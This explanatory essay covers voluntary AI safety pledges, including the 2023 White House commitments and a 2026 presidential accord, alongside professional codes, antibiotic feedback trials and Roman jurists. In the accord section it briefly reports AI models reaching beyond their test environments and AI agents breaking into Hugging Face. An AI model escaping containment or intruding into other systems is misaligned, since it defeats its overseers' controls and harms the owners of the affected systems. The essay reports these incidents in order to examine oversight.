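| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

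These figures come from the preprint, where the average across all sixteen companies is 53.3%. Wang and colleagues give it as 52% in the abstract of the published conference version. The preprint's individual scores average 52.5%, and those of the September group average 43% rather than 45%, so at least one company's listed score is probably slightly wrong.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. The preprint also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and no company met all three indicators. The next lowest average was 34%, for vulnerability reporting by outsiders, where half the companies scored zero.

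### What the scores measure

A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only under the sixth commitment. A company that had excellent security but published no details about it would therefore score the same as a company with no security.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that public disclosures are a fair basis for judging companies that made prominent public promises and say they support transparency. The rule also avoids rewarding secrecy, since the most secretive companies would gain the most from being given the benefit of the doubt. But it means the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. The problem is most serious for model weights, since describing a company's defences in detail could help a thief. Even there, at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably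 disclose more than they do.

Some scores are too generous. Half of the companies received full marks for watermarking although they didn't make models that generate sound or images. All sixteen earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Meta's work with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

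The study can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. Its search for evidence went back to the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, so a company could get credit for something it was already doing. The study also had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed. Every signatory reported its models' capabilities, for instance, but a company that wants to sell a model has good reason to do that anyway.

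Early signatories scored much higher than later ones. Both the July and September groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the difference is another case of selection.

Selection could also explain why members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored so well. The six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership may have helped, because the forum publishes technical reports partly to make voluntary commitments easier to keep. However, all six had also signed in the first round, and they include some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford large safety teams. Amazon and Meta joined the forum only in May 2024, ten months after they signed. Membership also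 raised the scores directly, because it was the main evidence the researchers accepted that a company shared information about risks, but this was only one of 30 indicators and accounts for little of the gap.

### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

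The text fits on one page. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
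- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names other executives who attended the White House meeting without signing: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models, so the Accord does not cover two large American developers.

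The Accord leaves much for the companies to decide. It sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and each company will hire its own auditor. None of the four layers includes a level of risk at which a company must delay or withdraw a model, and there is no penalty for a breach. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Zuckerberg described it as a start.

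The government then set up a task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it had adopted its charter by mid-October. Its members met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending for xAI. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but only to "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

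These dates come from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which lists deadlines but no completed steps. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the Accord. The deadlines at least make some failures easier to notice, such as a company not having an auditor on 1 January.

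### How the Accord compares with the 2023 pledges

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, targeted and open to public verification. A precise commitment states its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The Accord is more precise about structures, such as an auditor and a board committee, than about results. "Robust" controls, for example, could mean almost anything. The auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a company with modest controls that worked as designed would pass. The minimum standards due in January could solve this if the signatories agreed on common ones. They have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but the December timetable mentions only internal ones.

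The Accord is better targeted than the 2023 pledges because it applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. In 2023, companies that largely used other developers' models made the same promises about model weights as those that built their own, which may help explain why so many scored zero. Even so, Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same 2026 text as OpenAI, and none of the four layers concerns chips.

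The Accord is weakest on public verification. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing that lists what they have done under each commitment and explains what they would have done anyway. Under the Accord, however, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings, so outsiders may learn that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found. In the December timetable, the companies promised to announce only their process for introducing controls.

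### Do pledges lead to law or replace it?

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Floridi distinguishes iterative soft law, which moves step by step towards binding rules, from substitutive soft law, which takes the place of enforcement. His examples of iterative soft law include the data protection frameworks that preceded the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. He considers most international AI governance substitutive and thinks company safety policies can be too.

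Floridi argues that signing a declaration demands almost nothing of a company and refusing looks bad, so companies sign and change little. Officials can then report progress without legislating, and campaigners spend their limited time helping to draft principles. Members of the public see this activity and reasonably assume that someone is protecting them. Floridi calls this the "governance illusion" and argues that it can leave people worse off than if there were no declarations, because it reduces the pressure for real regulation. He speaks partly from experience, having advised several of the failed self-regulatory projects he describes, including one at Google. He also discloses that he led one of the initiatives he credits with shaping the EU's AI Act.

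The forecaster Wildeford is more hopeful in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, where he treats pledges as a normal stage in making regulation. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through their industry associations before American regulators built on them. Once a practice is common, courts can also use it to decide whether a company was negligent.

But Wildeford points out that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the promise in 2025. He also worries that AI is developing too fast to follow the path that aviation took over decades. Both writers think binding rules will be necessary, and they disagree mainly about whether pledges help bring those rules about.

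Floridi proposes four signs that soft law is iterative. An instrument with none of them is almost certainly substitutive, but one with all four may still never become law.

| Sign | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| An end date or a review | Intended to last until regulations cover the same issues | Board committees aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |
| A binding rule to follow, with a timetable | Officials promised an executive order and pursuit of legislation, without dates | Signatories say law may eventually make sense, without dates |
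| Specific duties for identifiable actors | Named companies, but many general duties | Named companies and four required structures |
| Monitoring or reporting | Public reports on models, but no monitoring of compliance | Reports to each company's own board |

Both sets of pledges show some of the signs, so the test is inconclusive. What happened to the 2023 commitments afterward depended more on who held office. Biden issued an executive order that placed mandatory requirements on companies, which suggested that the pledges were leading to law. Trump later rescinded the order, but the pledges remained in place.

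The signatories of the 2026 Accord wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. For now, the Accord is serving as a substitute for federal law. Trump's own approach has also become lighter. In June he ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Three months later he endorsed self-policing.

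The Accord could still contribute to state law. Floridi classes the ministerial statement from the 2024 Seoul summit as substitutive. Yet companies promised at the same summit to publish safety frameworks, and the following year California enacted a law requiring them. State legislators could similarly require the Accord's audits and board committees, even if Congress never does.

A formal model suggests that pledges can also work without industry-wide regulation, provided that someone punishes those who break them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race to develop AI using evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. Developers in the model can act independently or agree to act safely, and those who break the agreement face a sanction. The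 agreements led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-term race in the study, whether other developers or an institution imposed the sanctions. This approach is attractive because developers that make no promise remain free to take risks, some of which may benefit society.

The model by Han and colleagues depends on binding agreements, which the White House pledges are not. A company that broke its 2023 commitments faced no penalty under them. In the earlier condition, *p* × *L* > *c*, such a pledge raises *L*, the loss from being caught, only by the value of the company's reputation. The other signatories could impose sanctions themselves, perhaps by refusing to share safety research with an offender, but neither set of pledges has a procedure for this.

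### When a false pledge becomes a legal matter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can sanction a company over a deceptive pledge because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company made it voluntarily. In 2011, for example, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook accepted an order to stop misleading them, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

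The FTC's clearest case against an AI developer would involve a false statement about the present, such as a claim that an external auditor had approved its controls when none had. A broken promise about the future is harder to challenge, because companies can honestly change their plans. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after abandoning it. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care how the developer guards against biological weapons.

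Deception law, like California's fines for breaking a safety framework, gives companies a reason to say less. Wang and colleagues were trying to encourage them to say more by scoring silence as zero.

The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives. It describes growing pressure from federal agencies after a series of security breaches by AI agents, most notably in July 2026, when a large number of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Baker Botts does not connect the investigation to either set of White House pledges. The investigation could also end without charges.

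Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, which is investigating some of the industry's leading firms. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which agreed the Accord's deadlines with the companies. The task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies and is due to report around the beginning of February 2027. Ferguson has promised to enforce existing law strictly, but has also warned companies against using safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

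Private lawsuits could give the pledges legal weight too. Duball reports that a class action over the Hugging Face breach accuses OpenAI of violating a law on unauthorised access to computers. If Wildeford is right about negligence, plaintiffs in future cases could cite the Accord as evidence that a careful developer has controls to keep its models from hacking.

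## Professional codes and peer comparison: what controlled trials found

Companies sign pledges, but individual engineers, researchers and doctors make many of the decisions that safety guidance concerns. Professional bodies write guidance for these people, who are numerous enough for trials to choose at random who receives it. Random assignment avoids the selection problem that weakens the evidence on company pledges.

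### A code of ethics on its own

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018. The *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* requires every member to commit to ethical conduct, but it offers principles to weigh rather than "an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version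 and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read the same 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each, either chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most of the dilemmas came from questions programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, among either students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it.

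This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. With groups of about 50, the study could reliably detect an effect on the professionals only if the code shifted their answers to an evenly divided question by more than 25 percentage points. Some questions also left little room for improvement. For example, 32 of the 34 students in the control group refused to take company data home. The control group had heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics, not with no mention of ethics at all.

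Participants also read the code only once, for an imaginary employer, and only reported what they would do. They had no training, no colleagues to discuss the code with and no one holding them accountable. Fewer than half of the professionals were familiar with ACM before the study, so most had little reason to care about its approval. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

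Knowledge of a real case may have mattered more. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. However, knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

### Telling doctors how they compare

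Doctors have plenty of guidance against prescribing antibiotics for illnesses the drugs can't treat, but many do it anyway, which helps bacteria become resistant. Two large trials tested whether doctors followed this guidance more closely once they knew how they compared with their peers.

Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, identified 1,581 English general practices whose prescribing rates were in the top 20% for their area. They left out the most extreme practices, which might have had faulty data or unusual patients. At the end of September 2014, every doctor in 791 randomly chosen practices got a letter from England's Chief Medical Officer, the government's most senior medical adviser. The letter told them that their practice prescribed antibiotics at a higher rate than 80% of practices in the area. It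 also suggested three actions, such as offering a delayed prescription, and came with a leaflet to use with patients. The other 790 practices received nothing, and none of the doctors knew they were in a trial.

Over the next six months, pharmacies dispensed a monthly average of 126.98 antibiotic items per thousand patients for the practices that got the letter and 131.25 for the others, after adjustment for patients' age and sex and for past prescribing. The difference is 4.27 items, or 3.3%. The researchers estimate that the letter prevented 73,406 of about 2.25 million prescriptions. Without the adjustment for age and sex, that is about 14 fewer prescriptions per thousand registered patients over the six months.

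The effect was small, but printing and posting the letters cost only about 6p for each prescription avoided. Posters and leaflets urging patients not to expect antibiotics, tested in the same practices that winter, had no significant effect. The Chief Medical Officer, Sally Davies, also co-authored the trial, and its funder, Public Health England, helped to design it. However, the prescribing data are public, so others can check the result.

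*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports an 18-month trial with 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers counted only visits for illnesses such as flu and acute bronchitis, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics. All the clinicians, including those in control practices, received some education about the guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned practices to receive none, some or all of three interventions. In one, clinicians received a monthly email showing whether they were among the "top performers", those with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. In another, clinicians saw a computer prompt to justify an antibiotic in a written note, which colleagues could see in the patient's record. The third suggested alternative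 treatments and had no clear effect.

Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.1% to 13.1% of visits in the control practices, perhaps because of the education or because the clinicians knew researchers were watching. It fell from 19.9% to 3.7% with peer comparison and from 23.2% to 5.2% with written justification. Meeker and colleagues subtracted the fall in the control practices and credited peer comparison with a reduction of 5.2 percentage points and written justification with 7.0.

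| Intervention | Control group | Antibiotic prescriptions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Medical Officer's letter | No letter | 33 per 1,000 prescriptions that doctors would otherwise have issued |
| Monthly peer comparison | Education only | 52 per 1,000 visits where guidelines advise against antibiotics |
| Written justification | Education only | 70 per 1,000 visits where guidelines advise against antibiotics |

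The American interventions look much stronger partly because the researchers counted only prescriptions that guidelines advise against, while the English figures cover all antibiotics, including many that patients needed. If the American peer-comparison practices had only matched the control group's fall, their inappropriate prescribing rate would have ended at about 9%, and the emails removed more than half of that.

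The control group was essential to this result. In a smaller pilot of the same interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year. Clinicians who received the interventions did not improve significantly more than those who didn't, but without a control group the interventions would have looked very effective. Other trials of peer comparison have also had mixed results. Four of the seven in a review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, found a benefit, though two of the three that didn't were pilots.

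### Whether the effects lasted

The gap between the two groups of English practices showed no sign of shrinking over six months. At the end of March 2015 the researchers sent the letter to the control group as well, and in April the gap was no longer significant, as one would expect if the letter worked. Because both groups had now received the letter, the trial could not measure its effect beyond six months.

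In the year after the American trial's emails and prompts stopped, Medical Xpress (2017) reports, inappropriate prescribing rose from 4.8% to 6.3% among clinicians who had received peer comparison and from 6.1% to 10.2% among those who had written justifications. In control clinics it fell from about 14% to 12%. The end-of-trial rates in this report differ slightly from those in the original paper. The peer-comparison group's advantage over the control group therefore shrank from about nine percentage points to six, and the justification group's from about eight to two. Some of the peer-comparison group's remaining advantage predates the trial, since its practices started about four points below the control practices.

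The prompt probably worked mainly by embarrassing clinicians as they wrote an unjustified prescription, and the embarrassment ended when the prompt was removed. The emails may have changed what clinicians considered normal, which they could remember after the emails stopped. Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up, suggested that clinics might keep the interventions permanently.

### Why comparison may work better than a code

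Antibiotic prescriptions are single acts that can be counted, but it is hard to count how often a developer "respects privacy". The doctors also learned how they compared with a specific group, either practices in their own area or the best performers in the trial. The English letter came from someone whose medical authority its recipients recognised, while most of the developers in the ACM experiment had no connection with ACM.

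Nobody has shown which of these differences matters most. Hallsworth and colleagues say their trial can't separate the effects of the comparison, the sender and the practical advice, since every letter contained all three. These studies also don't show that a code is less effective than a letter, because the ACM experiment was far too small to detect a change of 3.3%, which took more than 1,500 medical practices to establish. A fair test would give some developers the code alone and others the code with a peer comparison, then count something they did at work.

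The results for written justification suggest that people also respond when colleagues can see them depart from the guidance, as theories of esteem predict. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials involving children, similarly found the most consistent improvements where clinicians had to account for their prescribing or received feedback on it.

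### How far this applies to AI companies

A doctor who withholds an unnecessary antibiotic loses little, except perhaps a disappointed patient's goodwill. The doctors in the trials therefore had a small *c*, the cost of following the guidance, and even mild embarrassment could outweigh it. A developer that delays a model for more testing could lose customers and investors, and the trials give little reason to think that an unflattering comparison would persuade a company to accept a large loss.

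Large organisations may also respond less than small ones. The effect of the English letter shrank by 0.47 items per thousand patients for each additional thousand patients registered with a practice. If that rate held, the letter would have had no effect on a practice with about 16,000 patients. Doctors in a large practice can more easily blame its average on their colleagues, and employees of an AI company with thousands of staff could do the same.

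AI companies also have few peers. Telling a practice that it prescribes more than 80% of its neighbours do is informative, but only about a dozen AI companies have safety frameworks, and they are rivals as well as peers. Stelling and colleagues gave most of those frameworks low scores, so a company could beat the average with a weak one. Comparing developers with the best performer, as in the American emails, would set a more demanding standard, but it would also require a measure that companies accepted as fair and a sender they all respected.

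The results apply more naturally to people and teams inside a company. For example, a developer could measure how long each engineering team leaves reported security flaws unfixed and send every team its rank each month. Improving would take modest effort, there could be dozens of teams to compare, and the company could test the scheme by starting with half of them. But a team could improve its figures by closing reports without fixing the flaws. The English trial had a similar weakness. It didn't measure patients' health, so it couldn't show that all the avoided prescriptions were unnecessary.

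### Impact statements at NeurIPS

AI researchers have their own professional guidance, which academic conferences can back by rejecting papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to add a statement about the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society. The statement did not count towards the page limit.

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains that reviewers checked whether authors had adequately addressed broader impacts, but the organisers didn't reject papers solely because of the statement. Reviewers could separately flag a paper for ethical concerns. Ethics advisers examined 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. This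 was enforcement, but it affected very few papers at a conference that published about 1,900, so most authors had little to lose by writing a bland statement.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), by Nanayakkara and colleagues, examined a sample of 300 statements and found that they varied in how specific and certain they were about consequences, and in whether they described good or bad ones. They covered subjects including privacy, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce harm. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which gathered all 1,898 statements, concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives and clear guidance on what organisers expect. Neither analysis can show whether writing a statement changed anyone's research. To find out, organisers would need to compare authors who had to write one with similar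 authors who didn't.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions on topics such as their work's limitations, its reproducibility and whether they have discussed possible harm to society. They may answer no if they explain why. Reviewers can spot a missing answer more easily than they can judge an essay, but an author can tick "yes" after writing one vague sentence about misuse. The checklist also doesn't give authors the comparison with peers that the antibiotic trials tested.

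Other conferences copied the idea, sometimes in a weaker form. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) gives the example of CVPR, a computer vision conference that adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 but only "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work.

### When guideline authors have industry ties

The researchers who ran the antibiotic trials assumed that the underlying medical guidance was sound. But many of the doctors who write guidelines also work for drug companies, for example as consultants or paid speakers. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a review by Nejstgaard and colleagues, pooled studies of whether documents by authors with such ties more often recommended a drug or device. It covered guidelines, reports by committees that advise drug regulators, opinion pieces and narrative reviews (articles that summarise research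 without a systematic method).

A risk ratio of 1 would mean that favourable recommendations were equally common with and without financial conflicts of interest.

| Type of document | Number analysed | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
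| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If half of the documents by authors without conflicts favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.26 would mean that about 63% of those by authors with conflicts did. For guidelines alone, the data are also compatible with no difference or a slight one in the other direction. Only the combined result is statistically clear, and the reviewers decided to combine the four types after planning their other analyses. But all four ratios are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

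Confounding is a bigger problem. Fifteen of the 21 studies in the review compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered. A company with an excellent drug might both attract more consultants and earn more recommendations. Companies may also hire doctors who already like their products. In that case the money didn't change anyone's mind, but a committee full of such doctors would still favour the company.

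Authors' professional interests could matter too. In one study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, those with radiologist authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, although the result was too imprecise to rule out chance. Cochrane advises readers to rely mainly on documents by authors without financial conflicts, and to be cautious when they can't find such documents.

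That advice is hard to follow when authors don't disclose their ties. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found that 135 of their 254 authors, or 53%, had conflicts of interest. Only one guideline included a statement about conflicts of interest, and it covered three authors.

Organisations that set rules for their own guideline committees don't always keep them. In *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 41 organisations reported requiring most members of a committee to be free of conflicts. Yet 25 of them had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to medical companies. Readers could have spotted the breach by comparing the rule with the disclosures, but only 17% of the guidelines in the study mentioned a conflict-of-interest policy.

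## Roman jurists: legal opinions that judges followed

Judges in ancient Rome relied for centuries on the opinions of jurists, experts who advised them on the law, although at first no law required it. The jurists were by convention unpaid, whereas doctors who write clinical guidelines often take money from companies with an interest in the result.

The jurists were private citizens who had studied the law. In early Rome, only the pontiffs, a college of aristocratic priests, knew the correct forms for bringing a lawsuit, and they kept their books secret. In the traditional story, which Mehmeti recounts in *Jurists and Political Authority in Ancient Rome*, a secretary named Gnaeus Flavius published the forms in about 304 BC, and prominent citizens outside the college then began to offer legal advice. Blackhurst warns in *The Impact of Juristic Writings on the Intellectual Development of Roman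 Law* that accounts of this change may be mythical.

Roman jurists taught, wrote books, advised magistrates and answered legal questions. Romans called such an answer a *responsum* (plural *responsa*). It is an example of an authoritative opinion, an answer that people follow because of who gave it. Many Muslims later followed the opinions of muftis for the same reason.

### From question to judgment

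Suppose that, in the first century AD, a thirteen-year-old boy whose father is dead buys a horse without his guardian's approval and refuses to pay. The purchase binds him only if he has reached puberty.

The seller goes to the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice. The praetor settles the form of the action, which fixes the question to be decided, and appoints a private citizen as judge. The judge has no legal training, and the praetor may not have much either, since most praetors treat the post as a step towards higher office.

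The two sides then look for legal opinions. Jurists of this period belonged to two schools, which disagreed about when a boy reached puberty. The Sabinians said it depended on his physical development, and the Proculians set it at fourteen for every boy. The seller describes the boy as physically mature to a Sabinian, who says the boy must pay. The guardian consults a Proculian and gets the opposite answer. Each jurist accepts the facts as his client describes them. The judge hears the evidence about the boy, chooses between the opinions and gives judgment.

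Most disputes were easier than this one. Blackhurst notes that jurists were usually just stating the accepted solution, so a judge who asked several of them would often have heard the same answer. The judge couldn't easily work out the law himself, and a respected opinion probably also protected him from the losing side's anger. When jurists disagreed, their reputations mattered as well as their arguments. Mehmeti observes that a jurist's standing could make his view more persuasive than another's.

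### Standing and command

The Romans called this standing *auctoritas* and contrasted it with *potestas*, an official's power to command and to punish disobedience. The praetor had potestas, but a jurist had it only if he also held office.

Augustus, the first emperor, wrote in his account of his reign that he surpassed everyone in auctoritas (standing) but had no more potestas (official power) than his colleagues in each office. Rosso Elorriaga (2021), in *La reinstitución de la jurisprudencia romana a través del ius publice respondendi*, considers that equality more apparent than real. But Augustus evidently expected readers to admire a ruler who led through his standing.

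Rosso Elorriaga argues that jurists originally owed their auctoritas to birth more than to learning. The first private jurists came from the same families as the senators and priests, and people respected their answers because they already respected the men. Mehmeti reports that by the last century of the Republic, many of the best jurists were equestrians, members of the wealthy order below the senators, and many came from Italian towns other than Rome. Expertise could evidently by then earn a man standing he hadn't inherited.

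### What jurists gained from free advice

Most jurists were rich enough to work for nothing, and they saw giving advice as a duty to their fellow citizens. In return they gained a reputation, friends and dependants, which were useful to a man seeking public office. Quintus Mucius Scaevola, perhaps the most eminent jurist of the Republic, held the consulship, the highest annual office, in 95 BC.

Scaevola's career is weak evidence that legal advice led to office, because he came from a family of consuls and might well have been elected anyway. Jurists without noble ancestors are a better test. Mehmeti, citing the historian Wolfgang Kunkel, says that giving advice helped them in particular to build a following and win office. Advice seems to have helped less towards the end of the Republic, when rousing speeches became an easier way to succeed in politics.

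The convention also had exceptions. Mehmeti reports a theory that men of lower rank took up the law in this period partly because it still paid well. Smith writes in *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology* that Massurius Sabinus, the Sabinian school's namesake, was reputedly so poor that he needed financial help from his pupils. Sabinus could have accepted their money without ever charging a litigant for an opinion. Under the emperors, jurists increasingly earned money from teaching and government posts.

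Jurists who charged no fee had one less reason to tell clients what they wanted to hear. But a jurist with political ambitions might still have wanted to please a powerful litigant, and a litigant who disliked one jurist's answer could presumably ask another.

### The right to answer with the emperor's authority

By the end of the Republic, so many people were giving legal opinions that judges struggled to know whom to trust. Augustus, who ruled from 27 BC to AD 14, responded by granting selected jurists the *ius respondendi*, a right to answer legal questions with the emperor's authority (*auctoritas*).

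Historians know about this right mainly from a short passage by Pomponius, a jurist of the second century AD. Albanese's *Appunti su D.1,2,2,48-50, e sulla storia dello ius respondendi* calls it the only fairly detailed testimony and points out flaws in the text. Pomponius says that before Augustus, anyone confident in his learning gave opinions, usually by writing to the judge. Augustus then allowed jurists to answer on his authority "in order to enhance the authority of the law", and they began to seek this permission as a favour.

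Pomponius seems to contradict himself. He also calls Sabinus the first person to give officially backed opinions, but Sabinus received the right from Tiberius, the emperor after Augustus. Rosso Elorriaga shares a common view that Pomponius meant the first equestrian, and that Augustus had given the right only to senators. This is plausible because Pomponius mentions Sabinus's rank in the same sentence.

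Pomponius adds that some former praetors asked the emperor Hadrian, who ruled from 117 to 138, for permission to give opinions. Hadrian replied that the right was earned and not merely begged for, and that he would be delighted if anyone who had confidence in himself would prepare to answer the public. He may have been insisting on merit, or politely declining to choose among the applicants.

The other main source is Gaius, who taught law in the second century. He reports that the emperor Hadrian set out the effect of jurists' opinions in a rescript, a written reply to an enquiry. If the jurists all agreed, their view had the force of a statute. If they disagreed, the judge could follow whichever opinion he wished. In the case of the boy and the horse, the judge would therefore have been free to choose. Unlike Hadrian's rule, which required agreement among experts, California's SB 53 enforces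 whatever each AI developer has promised in its own safety framework.

Gaius does not make clear whether "all" the jurists means every jurist with imperial permission or only those whose opinions the parties brought to court. If he meant only the opinions brought to court, unanimity would have been common rather than rare, and a litigant who produced the only opinion in the case might even have bound the judge with it.

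### Whether the right bound judges

Scholars have interpreted these passages in very different ways. The table follows Rosso Elorriaga's account of the main positions.

| Scholar | What the right was | Did it bind judges? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelli | Nothing, because Augustus never created it | No |
| Schulz | An honour, which left other jurists free to give responsa | No |
| Guarino | An honour under Augustus, and a formal privilege from Tiberius onwards | Not under Augustus |
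| Siber | Permission in advance for a single case, and a general licence from Tiberius onwards | Yes |
| De Visscher | Approval of an answer already given, and a general licence from Tiberius onwards | Yes |
| Magdelain | An exclusive licence to give responsa | Only when the jurists agreed |
| Kunkel | An exclusive licence to give responsa | Yes |

Cancelli argues that later editors altered the passage in Pomponius because they lived under emperors who made all the law and needed to explain how private citizens' opinions could ever have had legal force. Rosso Elorriaga finds this unlikely and notes that most scholars reject it. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian ordered the compilation of the Digest, a huge collection of extracts from the jurists, and told the compilers to use authors whom earlier emperors had authorised. His instruction is further evidence that the right existed,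 though it came five centuries after Augustus.

Scholars who accept that the right existed disagree partly about the judge's status. Schulz considered the judge a private citizen, whom another private citizen's opinion could not bind. Rosso Elorriaga replies that the judge was acting as part of the state because the praetor had appointed him, and that he had to obey an authorised jurist, who spoke with the emperor's auctoritas. On this view, a judge had to choose between authorised jurists when they disagreed, so Hadrian's rescript only confirmed what judges already did.

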